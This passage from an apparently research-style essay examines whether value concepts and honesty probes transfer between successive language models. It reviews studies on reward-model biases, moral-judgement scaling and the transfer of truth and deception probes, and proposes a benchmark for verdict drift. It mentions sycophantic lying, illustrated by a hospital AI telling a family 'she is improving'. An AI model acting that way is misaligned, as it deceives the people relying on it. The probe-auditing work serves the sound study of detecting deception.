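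Part of the disagreement comes from the *base model*, the language model that developers start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Llama or Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions preferred words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions preferred words about love and relationships. Training on about 100,000 preferences narrowed the gap, but a gap remained in a pair of models that another team trained on more than 630,000 preferences using a different method.

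The original language models differ in the same way. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 with a Gemma 2 model, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the measured gap generally grew with model size. This counts against the idea that larger models converge on one set of values. However, the measure gives more weight to words that a model assigns a higher probability, so the gap could also grow because larger models put more probability on their top answer.

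Both families treat love and freedom as good things but disagree about which is greater. As with the distances between representations, this disagreement matters mainly for goals that depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Several models also make errors that go beyond the ranking of good things, placing words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these groups appear in the training data mostly in answers that people rejected as unsafe. If so, the models learned a proxy for harm, and their agreement on this point would not be reassuring.

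### Moral judgements in larger models

Larger language models seem to come closer to people's judgments on one set of moral questions. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, on the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between a model's choices and human preferences was proportional to the model's size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large had a distance about 21% smaller, on average. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

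But people disagree with each other. In the original Moral Machine survey, for example, people in some countries preferred to spare the young more strongly than people in others, so a model can move closer to one country's preferences while moving away from another's.

Larger models also tend to give firmer verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that older models such as Llama-2-7B often gave both options in a dilemma a substantial probability, while Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.1 usually strongly favoured one. The paper suggests that this firmness probably comes from training on human preferences, which penalises non-committal answers. Most models leaned towards following rules. Firm answers can be a problem where people are split, because the model treats a borderline case as a clear one. If its successor is just as firm in the opposite direction, a goal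 that depends on the verdict will change abruptly even though the case is no clearer.

### Does a direction for honesty carry over?

An auditor would like to find a direction for honesty, harm or fairness in one model and use it in the next. Experiments on non-moral concepts suggest that this sometimes works if someone first fits a translation between the two models. For value concepts, the direct tests mostly concern truth and lying. Researchers fit a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, or lies from honest answers, and often report its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

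Within one family of models, a truth direction can still work after further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models, where it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements. These scores overstate how well the probe would work in use, because with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of statements, the typical probe caught only half of those it should have flagged.

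Results across model families are mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for deception transfers between families, but this result became less clear when the study controlled for answer length. A probe trained only on English lies also recognised lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) compares lies with honest denials in exactly the same words, which rules out clues from wording. One direction told them apart in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but failed in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

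Unfamiliar material causes more trouble:

| Where the probe learned | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | Negated translations from Spanish | 96% and 99% correct in two sizes of Llama 2 |
| Simple factual statements | The same kind of statement with "not" | Backwards in layers 4 to 10, good in the middle layers |
| TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions | Three other question sets | AUC 0.39 to 0.66 |
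| TruthfulQA | HaluEval, a set of invented answers | AUC 0.18 to 0.47 |

The first result comes from a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked it and found that the wording of the statements alone would have given 50%, so the probes had detected more than wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the failure on negations. An auditor could easily miss this failure because the probe was almost perfect on the statements it was trained on. The last two rows are from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). A new probe fitted on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the models separated right from wrong answers there, but along a direction almost unrelated to the original probe's. Fitting a probe on several datasets at once improved transfer in all five chat models tested.

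Whether a probe works on new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether an answer was correct. On other datasets, the Llama probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common label, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that baseline on average.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five types of truth, including ethical truth, and on several kinds of lying. Probes carried over to most of these but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The researchers conclude that a model has some general truth directions and others that apply only in certain domains. Training the models as chatbots moved sycophantic lying further away from the other types. A general honesty probe would therefore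 likely miss the lie if a hospital's AI system told a family "she is improving" because they hoped to hear it.

None of these experiments transfers a fairness direction from one model to another. The closest equivalent for harm is the misalignment direction, which failed in Olmo when only the training data differed. The tests of truth probes use statements with a definite answer, so they show little about how a model classifies cases that people disagree about.

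### Measuring how far the boundary moves

The experiment proposed earlier for "alive" would test increasingly capable models on the same borderline cases. For value concepts, it also needs a measure of how much people disagree. Without one, nobody could tell whether a changed verdict means the model has lost the concept or the case was always debatable.

Suppose researchers write 400 short cases about whether someone lied. Some are obvious, and others involve half-truths, polite evasions or statements that are true but misleading. They should write them fresh, so that no model has seen the verdicts in its training data. A few hundred people from several countries judge each case in their own language. If a share *p* of them say that the person lied, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is:

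disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The researchers then put the cases to each model in the series, in several wordings and languages, and count the verdicts that change from one model to the next. They should count clear and borderline cases separately, as an invented example shows. Two possible successors each change 20 of the old model's 400 verdicts:

| | 300 clear cases | 100 borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
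| People who share the majority view | 98% | 60% |
| Cases on which two people would disagree | about 12 | 48 |
| Verdicts that successor A changes | 0 | 20 |
| Verdicts that successor B changes | 20 | 0 |

Successor A differs from the old model much less than two people differ from each other. Successor B changes as many verdicts as A in total, but it changes more verdicts on clear cases than two people would dispute, so it has probably learned a different concept. Rewording the questions for a single model would show how many of the changes are noise. Comparing the first model in the series with the last would show whether the boundary fluctuates around one place or keeps moving in one direction.

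Repeating the procedure with "alive" and "unfair" would check the ratings from the five tests, which predict that "alive" should change least and "unfair" most. The series should include models from different developers, some of them trained mainly on text in other languages, to reduce the overlap in their training data. The researchers could also fit a probe for lying on the clear cases in the smallest model and translate it into each successor. If the probe failed in a successor whose verdicts had not changed, the model would still have the concept, but the auditor could no longer track it.

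A list of 400 cases has only about a 4% chance of containing a disagreement that occurs once in 10,000 cases, but a system that searches widely could find such a case. The researchers should also search automatically for new cases on which the old model and its successor give opposite verdicts. A second panel of people would judge those cases without knowing which model gave which verdict.
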